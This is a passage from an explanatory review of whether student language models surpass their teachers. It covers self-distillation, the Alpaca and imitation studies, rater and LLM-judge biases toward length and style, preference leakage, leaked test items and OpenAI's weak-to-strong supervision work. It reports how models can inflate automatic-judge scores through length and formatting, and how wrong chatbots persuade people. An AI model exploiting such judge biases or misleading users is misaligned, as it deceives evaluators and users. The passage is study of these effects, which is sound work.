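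It is less clear why the training is needed. A student that learned the truncated probabilities exactly would apply the sampling rules twice, once through its training and once when it answers. A developer could apply the rules twice to the original model directly, but the temperature comparison applied them only once. In a small simulation by the same researchers, the student's probabilities are exactly the teacher's after truncation. The student's best success rate is 13.8%, compared with 8.3% for the teacher, so applying the rules twice is enough to produce a gain there.

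The gibberish experiment is more puzzling. Without truncation during training, a student that copied the original model exactly would behave like that model at the product of the two temperatures, about 1.6 to 2.2 for the best results. The gain must then come either from temperatures that the comparison didn't cover or, as in the image networks, from the student's errors in copying.

The two 30-billion-parameter Qwen models' scores changed little outside competitive programming, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on writing shell commands fell from 47.5% to 31.7%. Llama's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, often because it answered mathematics questions with a block of code.

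Training on unfiltered samples also doesn't always help with programming. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) trained another model, Qwen3-4B, on its own solutions sampled at temperature 0.8, and it got worse on both versions of LiveCodeBench. The lower temperature may be part of the reason, but Zhang, Bai and colleagues used 0.8 for Llama and still saw a small gain. The method's name is also a poor guide to its results. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) includes a version that samples at temperature 1 without truncation, where the expected update is zero.

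Lee and Liang improved a model by training it on solutions it had checked itself. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and checked each one in three ways, five times over, without an answer key or the ability to run code. The researchers kept only the solutions that passed every check. Training on these raised the model's score from 59.3% to 69.3% on the 2026 AIME and from 39.3% to 46.0% on HMMT, another mathematics competition.

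This student beat the model that wrote its training data, but it was imitating that model combined with the filter. Lee and Liang also tested this combination by letting the original model write and check up to eight solutions for each test question, which took up to 168 calls per question. It scored 68.0% and 45.3%, close enough to the student's single-attempt results that the differences could easily be chance.

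## Chatbots trained on a stronger chatbot's answers and rated by people

The imitators described so far were scored on diagnoses, games or tests with known answers. Many requests to a chatbot, such as one for a polite email, have no single right answer, so developers often show people two answers and ask which is better. In 2023, several groups trained small open models on the answers of OpenAI's chatbots. Judging by people's preferences, some of these models seemed to have caught up with the chatbots they imitated.

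### Ninety wins to eighty-nine

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) described a chatbot they built at Stanford University for less than $600. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They then had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write more instructions in the same style and answer them, producing 52,000 examples. They used these to train Meta's LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions.

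Five students who worked on Alpaca compared its answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written each answer. The prompts were everyday requests, such as writing emails and social media posts, from a public set called self-instruct. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

Alpaca's share of the wins is 50.3%, with a standard error of √(0.503 × 0.497 / 179) = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 43% to 58%. The one-win lead is therefore no evidence that Alpaca was better, and the result is even consistent with people preferring the teacher 57% of the time. The five raters had also helped build Alpaca, so they weren't a typical sample of its users.

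Several of the same researchers soon ran a larger test, reported in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). Sixteen crowdworkers compared Alpaca with its teacher on 805 instructions from five public sets, including self-instruct. Alpaca won 40.7% of the comparisons, with a standard error of 1.7 points, so people clearly preferred the teacher.

The two results differ by 9.6 points, with a standard error of 4.1, so luck probably isn't the whole explanation. The choice of prompts may also have helped Alpaca. According to the documentation of AlpacaEval, a related test that uses an automatic judge, self-instruct was the worst of the five sets at distinguishing between models. If both models can handle most of the prompts, the ratings will be nearly even, however much the models differ on harder ones.

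### The False Promise study

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of imitation more thoroughly, with ChatGPT as the teacher. Their students started from three base models (models without instruction training): GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. They varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, mostly taken from conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online.

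They then had 71 crowdworkers compare the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, with three people judging each pair. The majority rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

That figure combines wins and ties, so it doesn't mean the student was ahead. If two equally good chatbots tie on 40% of the prompts, each wins 30%, and each is "equal or better" on 70%. The ratings suggest the student was roughly level with ChatGPT.

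On tests with known answers, however, training on the conversations left accuracy about the same as the base model's or lowered it, and adding more conversations didn't help. This was true of all four tests the researchers used: MMLU for exam questions, Natural Questions for facts, HumanEval for programming and GSM8K for school mathematics. The 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

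The student's score may have fallen because Natural Questions counts only exact matches as correct and a model that has just learned to chat may give wordier answers, so the fall doesn't prove that the student forgot facts. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the fall to the mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. But the students were far behind ChatGPT before the training, and imitation closed little or none of that gap.

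A weakness of the study is that people rated answers to one set of prompts while the accuracy tests used others. The researchers removed coding prompts from the human comparison because crowdworkers can't reliably check code. They also don't report how many errors the rated answers contained, so some of the 70% may really have been as good as ChatGPT's.

### Why style is easier to copy than knowledge

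Gudibande and colleagues also measured how closely the students copied ChatGPT's style. ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt vary, so the researchers used a second ChatGPT answer to each prompt as a rough upper limit on similarity.

| | LLaMA before imitation | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
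| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By the end of training, the student matched its teacher almost as closely as possible in these respects. It had learned the tone within the first 20 million tokens.

Tone and layout are easy to learn because they recur throughout the training data. If half of 50,000 answers contain a list, the student is trained on 25,000 lists, and each shifts its probabilities in the same direction. The capital of Tanzania may come up once or not at all. For most facts, the student relies on what its base model learned from about a thousand times as much text. Alpaca, for instance, gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974.

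Imitation can teach a student to make things up. If ChatGPT's answers contain many dates that the student has never learned, the student can't reproduce them from knowledge, but it can lower its loss by learning to state a date confidently in those places. Gudibande and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to avoid introducing new knowledge at this stage of training.

In one example, ChatGPT and a student model both explain how one machine learning method improves on another. Both answers open with an overview, list numbered differences and close with a summary, but ChatGPT's is mostly correct and the student's is completely wrong.

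### What imitation did improve

Imitation did teach the models to follow instructions. In Dubois and colleagues' test, LLaMA 7B won only 6.5% of comparisons with text-davinci-003 before imitation training, 44.3% after training on 10,000 of the teacher's answers, and 40.7% after training on all 52,000. The drop from 44.3% to 40.7% could easily be due to chance, but the extra 42,000 answers clearly brought no large gain.

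Students also improved on tasks that their training data covered well. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, as well as summaries of 200,000 online posts. They trained separate students on each dataset. The summary scores below measure how many words a news summary shares with one written by a person.

| Model | Training data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
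|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | General conversations | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | Examples of the task | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | General conversations | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | Examples of the task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

On Natural Questions, training on task examples closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger student and ChatGPT. The 6,000 short answers probably taught the student to give facts it had already learned in the form the test required, since they are unlikely to have contained many of the facts on the test. The students trained on conversations also became less toxic, because the style they imitated includes ChatGPT's caution as well as its use of lists.

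A larger base model raised both the human ratings and the test scores. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should work on better base models instead of collecting more imitation data.

Their pessimistic conclusions about imitation apply to small base models and ordinary chat answers. Developers later trained stronger base models on long written reasoning, and these students did get better at solving problems. A habit such as checking a result may transfer because it can recur in thousands of worked solutions, much as tone recurs in chat answers. Most of a student's ability may still come from its base model if the training mainly makes existing knowledge easier to use, as it seemed to in *Solving Without Stopping*.

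### Do raters notice mistakes?

Researchers can test whether people prefer well-presented wrong answers only if they know which answers are wrong. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, sometimes with deliberate errors, and corrected the results by hand. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. They had 377 crowdworkers compare pairs of answers and turned the choices into chess-style ratings. They also gave 200 of the comparisons to 20 "experts", who had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but weren't necessarily specialists in the topics.

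| Type of answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

These ratings imply that crowdworkers would choose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one 58% of the time, and experts only 31% of the time. Crowdworkers did give correctness some weight, since they would choose the correct one of two long answers 59% of the time. The experts' figures are rough because they rest on few comparisons, but the two groups' ratings differ a lot.

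The crowdworkers who rated Alpaca also preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and an answer with a list over one without 69% of the time. In AlpacaEval's analysis of the same project's data, a rule that always picks the longer answer matched the majority's choice 62.2% of the time, while a single human rater matched it 65.7% of the time. But length alone wasn't enough to win. LLaMA without instruction training wrote the longest answers of the systems Dubois and colleagues measured, averaging 950 characters, and almost always lost.

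Copying the teacher's style can make a student look as good as the teacher, but to win on style, the student needs more of what raters like than the teacher has. Dubois and colleagues produced such a student by taking the model trained on 10,000 answers and training it further on crowdworkers' preferences. Its win rate against text-davinci-003 rose from 44% to 55%, which is about three standard errors above 50%.

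That student had an outside signal, so it was no longer a pure imitator. It is also unclear what it learned from the signal. Its average answer grew from 278 characters to more than 600, but Dubois and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had become more accurate. When they asked who made Berlin, the original student credited the German people in one sentence. The retrained student wrote a paragraph of history that wrongly called Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor.

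ChatGPT's win rate against the same opponent was 52.9%, slightly lower than this 7-billion-parameter student's. The researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and they think this limit kept it from scoring higher. People preferred the student's answers to its teacher's, but length may account for much of the lead.

### Evidence from 2026

Style still correlates with winning votes. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 human votes between answers of different lengths. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. With the models and the other measured features held constant, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% better odds of winning, which raises a 50% chance to 52.6%. The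 increase in odds was 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary.

These effects are modest, and they might not be mistakes by the voters. A longer answer can be more complete, and a better model may organise its answers more clearly. The full adjustment for style lowered the model ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests with known answers, from 0.72 to 0.64. If style only misled people, removing its estimated influence should have raised the correlation. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that changes the presentation but not the content could separate bias from quality.

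People can judge an answer's correctness fairly well when they have something to check it against. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters saw the background material for each question and two answers. When they preferred one answer, their choice matched a language model's correctness scores in 41 of 57 cases (72%). They rated another 39 pairs as equally good.

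Ordinary users rarely have such material available. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 12 chatbot responses that contained factual claims and found errors in nine. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. That sample is tiny, but a larger experiment provides similar evidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

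*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied persuasion instead of ratings. Participants answered difficult reasoning questions, then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. Without feedback, a chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and one that had always been right 38% of the time, a difference that was not significant. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time and the one that had always been right 67% of the time.

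## Chatbots scored by an automatic judge

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, 1,000 comparisons by crowdworkers cost $300 and take about ten hours, while GPT-4 Turbo makes the same number in under 15 minutes for $5.50. Many developers therefore use a strong language model as the judge.

Small imitators again seemed to catch up with an official chatbot when such a judge scored them. In *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), base models trained only on the answers of Meta's Llama 3 chatbots matched or passed the official Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the AlpacaEval 2 test. Meta had trained that model on more than 10 million examples, while most of the imitators learned from 300,000. To tell whether any imitator beat its own teacher, we need to know which Llama model wrote its training data and how the test computes its scores.

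### How AlpacaEval works

In AlpacaEval 2, the tested model and a baseline model each answer 805 fairly simple instructions. GPT-4 Turbo then compares each pair of answers, shown in random order, and assigns a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model compared with itself gets 50%. GPT-4 Turbo is also the usual baseline, but researchers can use any other model, including a student's teacher.

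Like the crowdworkers, the judge tends to choose longer answers, which makes the test easy to exploit. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers with the answers it gave when asked to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Against the ordinary answers, the detailed ones had a win rate of 64.3% and the concise ones 22.9%.

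They correct for this by estimating what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. For a tested model m and a baseline b, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each instruction x:

log-odds that the judge prefers m = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%. The θ terms measure the judge's general preference for each model's answers. ΔL is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, σ is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions, and φ is the weight of length. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ terms allow difficulty to affect one model more than the other. To get the length-controlled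 win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, convert the log-odds back into probabilities and average them.

Suppose a student and its teacher answer 800 equally difficult instructions. On 600 of them the student's answer is longer by a fixed amount, and the judge prefers it 60% of the time. On the other 200 it is shorter by the same amount, and the judge prefers it 40% of the time. The student's raw win rate is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, almost three standard errors above 50%. The log-odds of a win are +0.405 when the student's answer is longer and −0.405 when it is shorter, so in the regression, length accounts for the entire result. Setting the length term to zero gives a length-controlled win rate of 50%. If the student had instead won 65% and 45% of the time, its length-controlled win rate would be 55%.

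### Magpie's students and their teachers

To make their training data, Xu and colleagues gave a Llama 3 chatbot only the marker that opens a user's turn. The chatbot continued the text with a plausible request, and they then had it answer that request with greedy decoding. They generated one collection, Magpie-Air, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another, Magpie-Pro, with the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

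The students that most clearly beat Llama-3-8B-Instruct were trained on Magpie-Pro. One had a win rate of 53.4% against it (52.1% with length control) and another 56.8% (51.2%). But their teacher was the 70-billion-parameter model, so these results don't show a student beating its teacher. Most of the Qwen base models that Xu and colleagues trained on Magpie-Pro beat Alibaba's official chat versions, but those weren't their teachers either.

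Llama-3-8B-Instruct was the teacher only for the students trained on Magpie-Air. The table gives their win rates against it. They all started from the 8B Llama 3 base model.

| Student's training | Win rate against its teacher | With length control |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 exchanges | 48.8% | 46.8% |
| 300,000 exchanges | 48.1% | 48.6% |
| 3 million exchanges | 48.4% | 50.6% |
| 300,000 filtered exchanges | 50.8% | 49.3% |
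| 300,000 two-turn conversations | 51.4% | 49.6% |
| Imitation, then preference training | 79.6% | 75.1% |

The standard errors are about 1.4 points, so none of the five students trained by imitation alone has a clear lead over the teacher. Two are slightly ahead on the raw win rate and a different one is slightly ahead with length control, as one would expect if all five were about level with the teacher.

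The exchanges in Magpie-Air averaged 426 tokens, compared with 67 in Alpaca's training data. Xu and colleagues filtered them by keeping clear and reasonably difficult requests, removing poor answers with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and then keeping the 300,000 longest answers that remained. Filtering raised the student's raw win rate by 2.7 points but its length-controlled win rate by only 0.6. This suggests that the filtered student wrote longer answers on the test and gained mainly from that, though *Magpie* doesn't report how long the students' answers were. The differences are small enough that chance could also explain them.

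The same thing happened when GPT-4 Turbo was the baseline. The filtered student's raw win rate was 24.0% and its teacher's was 22.6%. With length control, the student's win rate was 22.7% and the teacher's was 22.9%.

*PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trained a student on the same filtered data but used GPT-4o as the judge, and got a worse result. The student's win rate against its teacher was 47.4%, or 43.8% with length control, which is more than three standard errors below 50%. Changing the judge also reversed the result for a Magpie-Pro student. With length control, the student led Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 2.2 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but trailed by 4.3 points with GPT-4o, 5.3 with GPT-4.1 mini and 6.4 with GPT-5. Without length control, it led by 3.0 points with GPT-4.1 mini.

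Even a real tie on AlpacaEval wouldn't mean that the student was as capable as its teacher. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder requests also judged by a GPT model, the filtered student scored 14.9% and its teacher 20.6%. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the student got 52.2% right and the teacher 71.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute the student's weakness in reasoning to the small share of reasoning tasks in the training data. The imitators of ChatGPT had shown the same pattern.

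The last student in the table beat its teacher by a wide margin, including on Arena-Hard, where it scored 35.9% to the teacher's 20.6%. But its training went beyond imitation. After the imitation stage, Xu and colleagues had the teacher write five answers to each of 100,000 requests, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. They then trained the student to make the best answers more likely relative to the worst, so it also learned from the reward model's judgments, which did not come from the teacher.

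Length control removed less than 5 points of this lead, so length explains little of it. It is harder to tell how much of the rest comes from better content. A reward model and a GPT judge can share other preferences, so training a student to score well with one may also raise its score with the other. A student trained the same way on Magpie-Pro data matched GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-controlled win rate of 50.1%. It seems unlikely that the student was as capable, since it has only 8 billion parameters.

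### What length control leaves in

Length control adjusts only for length, so a student can still gain from lists, bold text or a confident tone. It also doesn't lower the score of a fluent false answer that is as long as the true one. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, GPT-4, the judge in the first version of the test, chose the answer with a list 69% of the time when only one of the two answers had one. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding such features to the regression, but this requires knowing which features to measure.

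The correction can also remove too much, because a longer answer is sometimes the better one. If a student writes its longest answers on the subjects it knows best, the regression may also count the effect of its knowledge as an effect of length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) had GPT-4 write answers within set word limits. It found that length control made the scores for different lengths more even, but that alone doesn't show whether they should have been even.

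The raw win rate of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 ranged from 9.2% when Dubois and colleagues asked for concise answers to 24.4% when they asked for detailed ones. With length control, the win rate still ranged from 18.2% to 30.3%. These win rates can't show whether the regression missed much of the judge's bias or the detailed answers were really better.

A correction can also create a new weakness. When Dubois and colleagues tested a set of mostly near-empty answers, a simple form of length control raised the set's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. With a safeguard added, the win rate was still 12.2%.

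### Judges related to the teacher

If the model that wrote a student's training data is also the judge, the student may score well because its answers resemble the judge's own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three models that served as both teachers and judges: GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge the students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

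The preference leakage score for a pair of students is the mean of their two relative gains. A student's relative gain is its win rate with its own teacher as judge, minus its average win rate with the two teachers as judges, as a share of that average. If each student gets 60% from its own teacher and 40% from the other's, its average is 50% and its relative gain is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%, so the leakage score is also 20%.

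| The two teachers, also the judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

In an evenly matched pair, a leakage score of 23.6% means that each student wins about 62% of the comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other student's teacher is. That effect is large enough to decide which student appears better.

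The near-zero results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 show that a judge doesn't always favor its own students. Perhaps those two models prefer similar answers. The main experiment also has no independent measure of quality, so the leakage score can't separate unfair preference from a legitimate difference in standards. If Gemini prefers short answers and its students learn to write them, it will prefer the students' answers even if their source has no effect on its judgment.

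Two further tests give some evidence of bias. In one, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove their style while keeping their meaning. This reduced the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. If the rewriting left the content unchanged, at least part of the preference was for style rather than content.

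The other test used comparisons that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a model such as Alpaca or Vicuna, trained on the outputs of OpenAI's chatbots. Measured against the human verdicts, GPT-4 wrongly chose that model's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected it. Length or style might account for some of this, because the test doesn't hold them constant.

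Recognition doesn't seem to explain why the judges favour their own students. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their students' answers, their accuracy was about the same as chance. But a small classifier trained to tell three students' answers apart named the right student 82% of the time, so the teachers had left detectable traces in the answers.

Leakage was weaker when the judge was closely related to the teacher but not the teacher itself. It averaged 8.9% when the judge was another model from the teacher's series, as when GPT-4 Turbo judged a student of GPT-4o, and 2.8% when the judge came from an older series. Leakage also rose steadily with the teacher's share of the training data and was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

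### Can this favour a student over its own teacher?

Li and colleagues compared students only with each other. A judge that favors a teacher's style will usually favor both the teacher and its student when they compete. Suppose the style adds 0.4 to the teacher's log-odds of winning, and the student, having copied three quarters of it, gains 0.3. If their answers are otherwise equally good, the student's log-odds against the teacher are −0.1, so it wins 47.5% of the time. Against an unrelated model of the same quality, it would win 57% of the time. Preference leakage can therefore make an imitator look better than its competitors without helping it beat the model it imitates.

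The student can gain an advantage over its teacher only if its answers have more of something the judge scores highly. This can happen when the developer selects the most extreme examples of the teacher's style, as Xu and colleagues did by keeping the longest answers. It can also happen when a model related to the judge influences the student's training but not the teacher's. For example, a developer might use Llama to write the answers, GPT-4o to choose between them, and then GPT-4o again to judge whether the student is better than Llama.

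Li and colleagues tested something close to this last case. They trained students on human-written answers, then had GPT-4o or Gemini choose the better answer in each pair and trained the students on those choices. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the students copied the judges' own answers. A score of 5.2% would raise a win rate of 50% to only about 53%. That is enough to make a tie look like a lead, but far too little to explain a win rate of 75% or 80%.

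The judge's relationship with the teacher also can't explain the ties in *Magpie*, because a Llama model wrote the answers and a GPT model judged them. That relationship is a concern for the model Yin and colleagues built themselves, because GPT-4o both wrote its training answers and judged it. They reported a length-controlled win rate of 52.4% against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their model also scored higher than Llama-3-8B-Instruct when GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 mini was the judge, but both belong to the same family as its teacher. In any case, it wasn't trained to imitate Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

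### Leaked test questions

Tests with fixed answers don't depend on a judge's taste, but they have a similar flaw, because a model can score points by remembering questions and answers from its training data. Suppose a student would normally get 70% of a test right but has memorised the correct answers to a tenth of the questions. Its score on that tenth rises from 70% to 100%, which raises its overall score to 73%. A gain of that size could account for a student's typical lead over its teacher.

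Leaked test questions, like preference leakage, matter here only if they help the student more than the teacher. If a developer accidentally includes test questions among the prompts and the teacher answers them, the student learns the teacher's answers, including the mistakes. Even if it memorized those answers perfectly, it would only match the teacher on the leaked questions. To score higher, it would have to get correct answers from elsewhere, such as the text its base model was trained on or a filter that uses the test's answer key.

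Li and colleagues note that larger models are usually more prone to memorising test items, but their smallest students showed the most preference leakage. They suggest that small models mainly pick up features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting. A small student may therefore gain less from leaked test items than its larger teacher.

Researchers can search the training data for test questions unless the developer keeps the data private, but a search for matching text can miss a translated question. It is safer to use questions written after both models finished training.

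### How biased are current judges?

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five language-model judges from 2026 and found that the tendency to favour an answer because of its position had almost disappeared. All five still showed a bias related to wordiness, and an answer's emotional tone or appeals to authority could also affect their verdicts.

Using several judges may not help much, because they often seem to make the same mistakes, and a vote can't cancel those out. In the same study, some shifts in emotional tone changed almost every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none.

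Judges also favour related models. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment with 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations, in which models favoured job applications written by their own family, regardless of quality. The bias ranged from 67% to 82% and was highest for GPT-4o. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that found a preference for the same family even when judges had to follow a detailed marking scheme. It also cites a warning that simple comparisons can mistake a difference in quality for bias, since a strong model may prefer its own family's answers because they are better.

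Defenders of automatic judges reply that the scores still agree well with human preferences. In AlpacaEval's first version, the GPT-4 judge matched the majority of human raters 69.2% of the time, more often than a single human rater did. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people vote between anonymous chatbots. Length control raised AlpacaEval 2's rank correlation with it from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Dubois and colleagues also found that judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral ranked five models in the same order, and that Anthropic's judge rated GPT-4 Turbo's answers above its own.

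This is good evidence that such a judge can tell strong chatbots from weak ones, at least as rated by human voters, who are themselves influenced by style. It is much weaker evidence that the judge can tell which is better when a student and its teacher are nearly equal in quality. If a judge ranked 38 models but swapped first with second, third with fourth, and so on, its ranking would still have a correlation of 0.996 with the correct one.

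## Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

A student can outscore its teacher by much more if it is the more capable model to begin with. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had small language models label training data for much larger ones, up to GPT-4. The larger models consistently scored higher than the small ones. Burns and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalization. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used the small models as stand-ins for the people.

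### How the experiment worked

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had the same general design and pretraining data. The computation that went into them differed by a factor of up to ten million. For each task, the researchers trained three models:

- **The supervisor** is a small model trained on correct labels. It then labels new examples.
- **The student** is a large model trained on the supervisor's labels.
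- **The ceiling** is the same large model trained on correct labels instead.

The ceiling estimates how well the student could do the task with perfect supervision. Burns and colleagues use it to define the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling's score − supervisor's score).

It is 0 if the student is no better than its supervisor and 1 if the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones.

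In a side experiment with photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that got 56.6% right. One student scored 64.2% and had a ceiling of 74.9%, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3 = 42%. A less capable student scored only 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was 58%. The less capable student had the higher PGR despite its smaller lead over the supervisor, because PGR measures that lead as a share of the gap between the supervisor and the student's ceiling.

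The main experiment covered three kinds of task.

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language data sets | Yes or no, on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when the two models were closer in size |
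| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot answers people preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Low temperature can't explain the students' lead over their supervisors in chess, because both used greedy decoding. Pooling can't explain it either, since each student had only one supervisor.

For a given supervisor, PGR rose with the size of the student on the language tasks but fell on the chess puzzles. Training models of intermediate size, with each one labelling data for the next, helped in chess but brought only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modelling.

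### Prior knowledge

Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the large student model can already make many distinctions, so the labels only have to indicate which one the developer wants. They don't have to teach the task.

Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews as positive or negative and is right 75% of the time. The student can already tell positive reviews from negative ones 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's. The student's judgement then matches 72.5% of the supervisor's labels, while an irrelevant feature, such as whether the film is a comedy, matches about half. Training therefore favours the student's judgement over the irrelevant feature, and a student that relies on its judgement scores 95%, 20 points more than its supervisor. But if the student can also predict the supervisor's mistakes, it can match every label, and it then scores only 75%.

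The chess puzzles provide some of the most direct evidence for this explanation. The models' pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher, so the large models could solve some puzzles without further training. Some students with much weaker supervisors ended up worse than they had been before training on the labels. Any lead those students had over their supervisors must have come from pretraining, because the imitation training made them worse.

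On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after training on correct labels. Five examples can hardly teach a model to judge ethical questions, so these models must have had most of the ability already.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether making a task more familiar would raise PGR. Before using the reward modelling labels, they trained the students on the text of the chatbot conversations, without indicating which answers people had preferred. PGR rose by 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. However, some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the text may have contained information about what a good answer looks like.

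### Copied mistakes

The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student often agreed with its supervisor on noticeably more questions than the supervisor got right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, both must give the same wrong answer on at least 10%.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks and 5 points in reward modelling. A developer would need the correct answers to know when to stop, so Burns and colleagues don't count this as a valid method. They also note that with unlimited data, the student should copy the supervisor perfectly and PGR should fall to zero.

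To reduce this copying, they added a confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers. On a yes/no question, the student's target becomes

(1 − α) · (supervisor's probability of yes) + α · (student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1).

For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training and stays there. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 60% and the student is confident that the answer is "no", the target for "yes" is then 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0 = 15%. Without the extra term, the target would be 60%, which would push the student towards the supervisor's answer.

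The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It mainly reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor on questions the supervisor had got wrong. It made results slightly worse when the student was not much larger than its supervisor. The loss also uses a little outside information, because the rounding assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common. This assumption usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few cases.

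How much a student gains depends on whether it can predict the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues built supervisors that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce their answers exactly. Those students hardly improved on their supervisors. When the researchers instead placed the same number of mistakes at random, the students were much more accurate than the labels, because random mistakes largely cancel out. The mistakes of real language models seem to fall somewhere between these two cases. Larger students copied fewer of them than smaller students, although they had more capacity to learn them.

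### When the gain equals the disagreement

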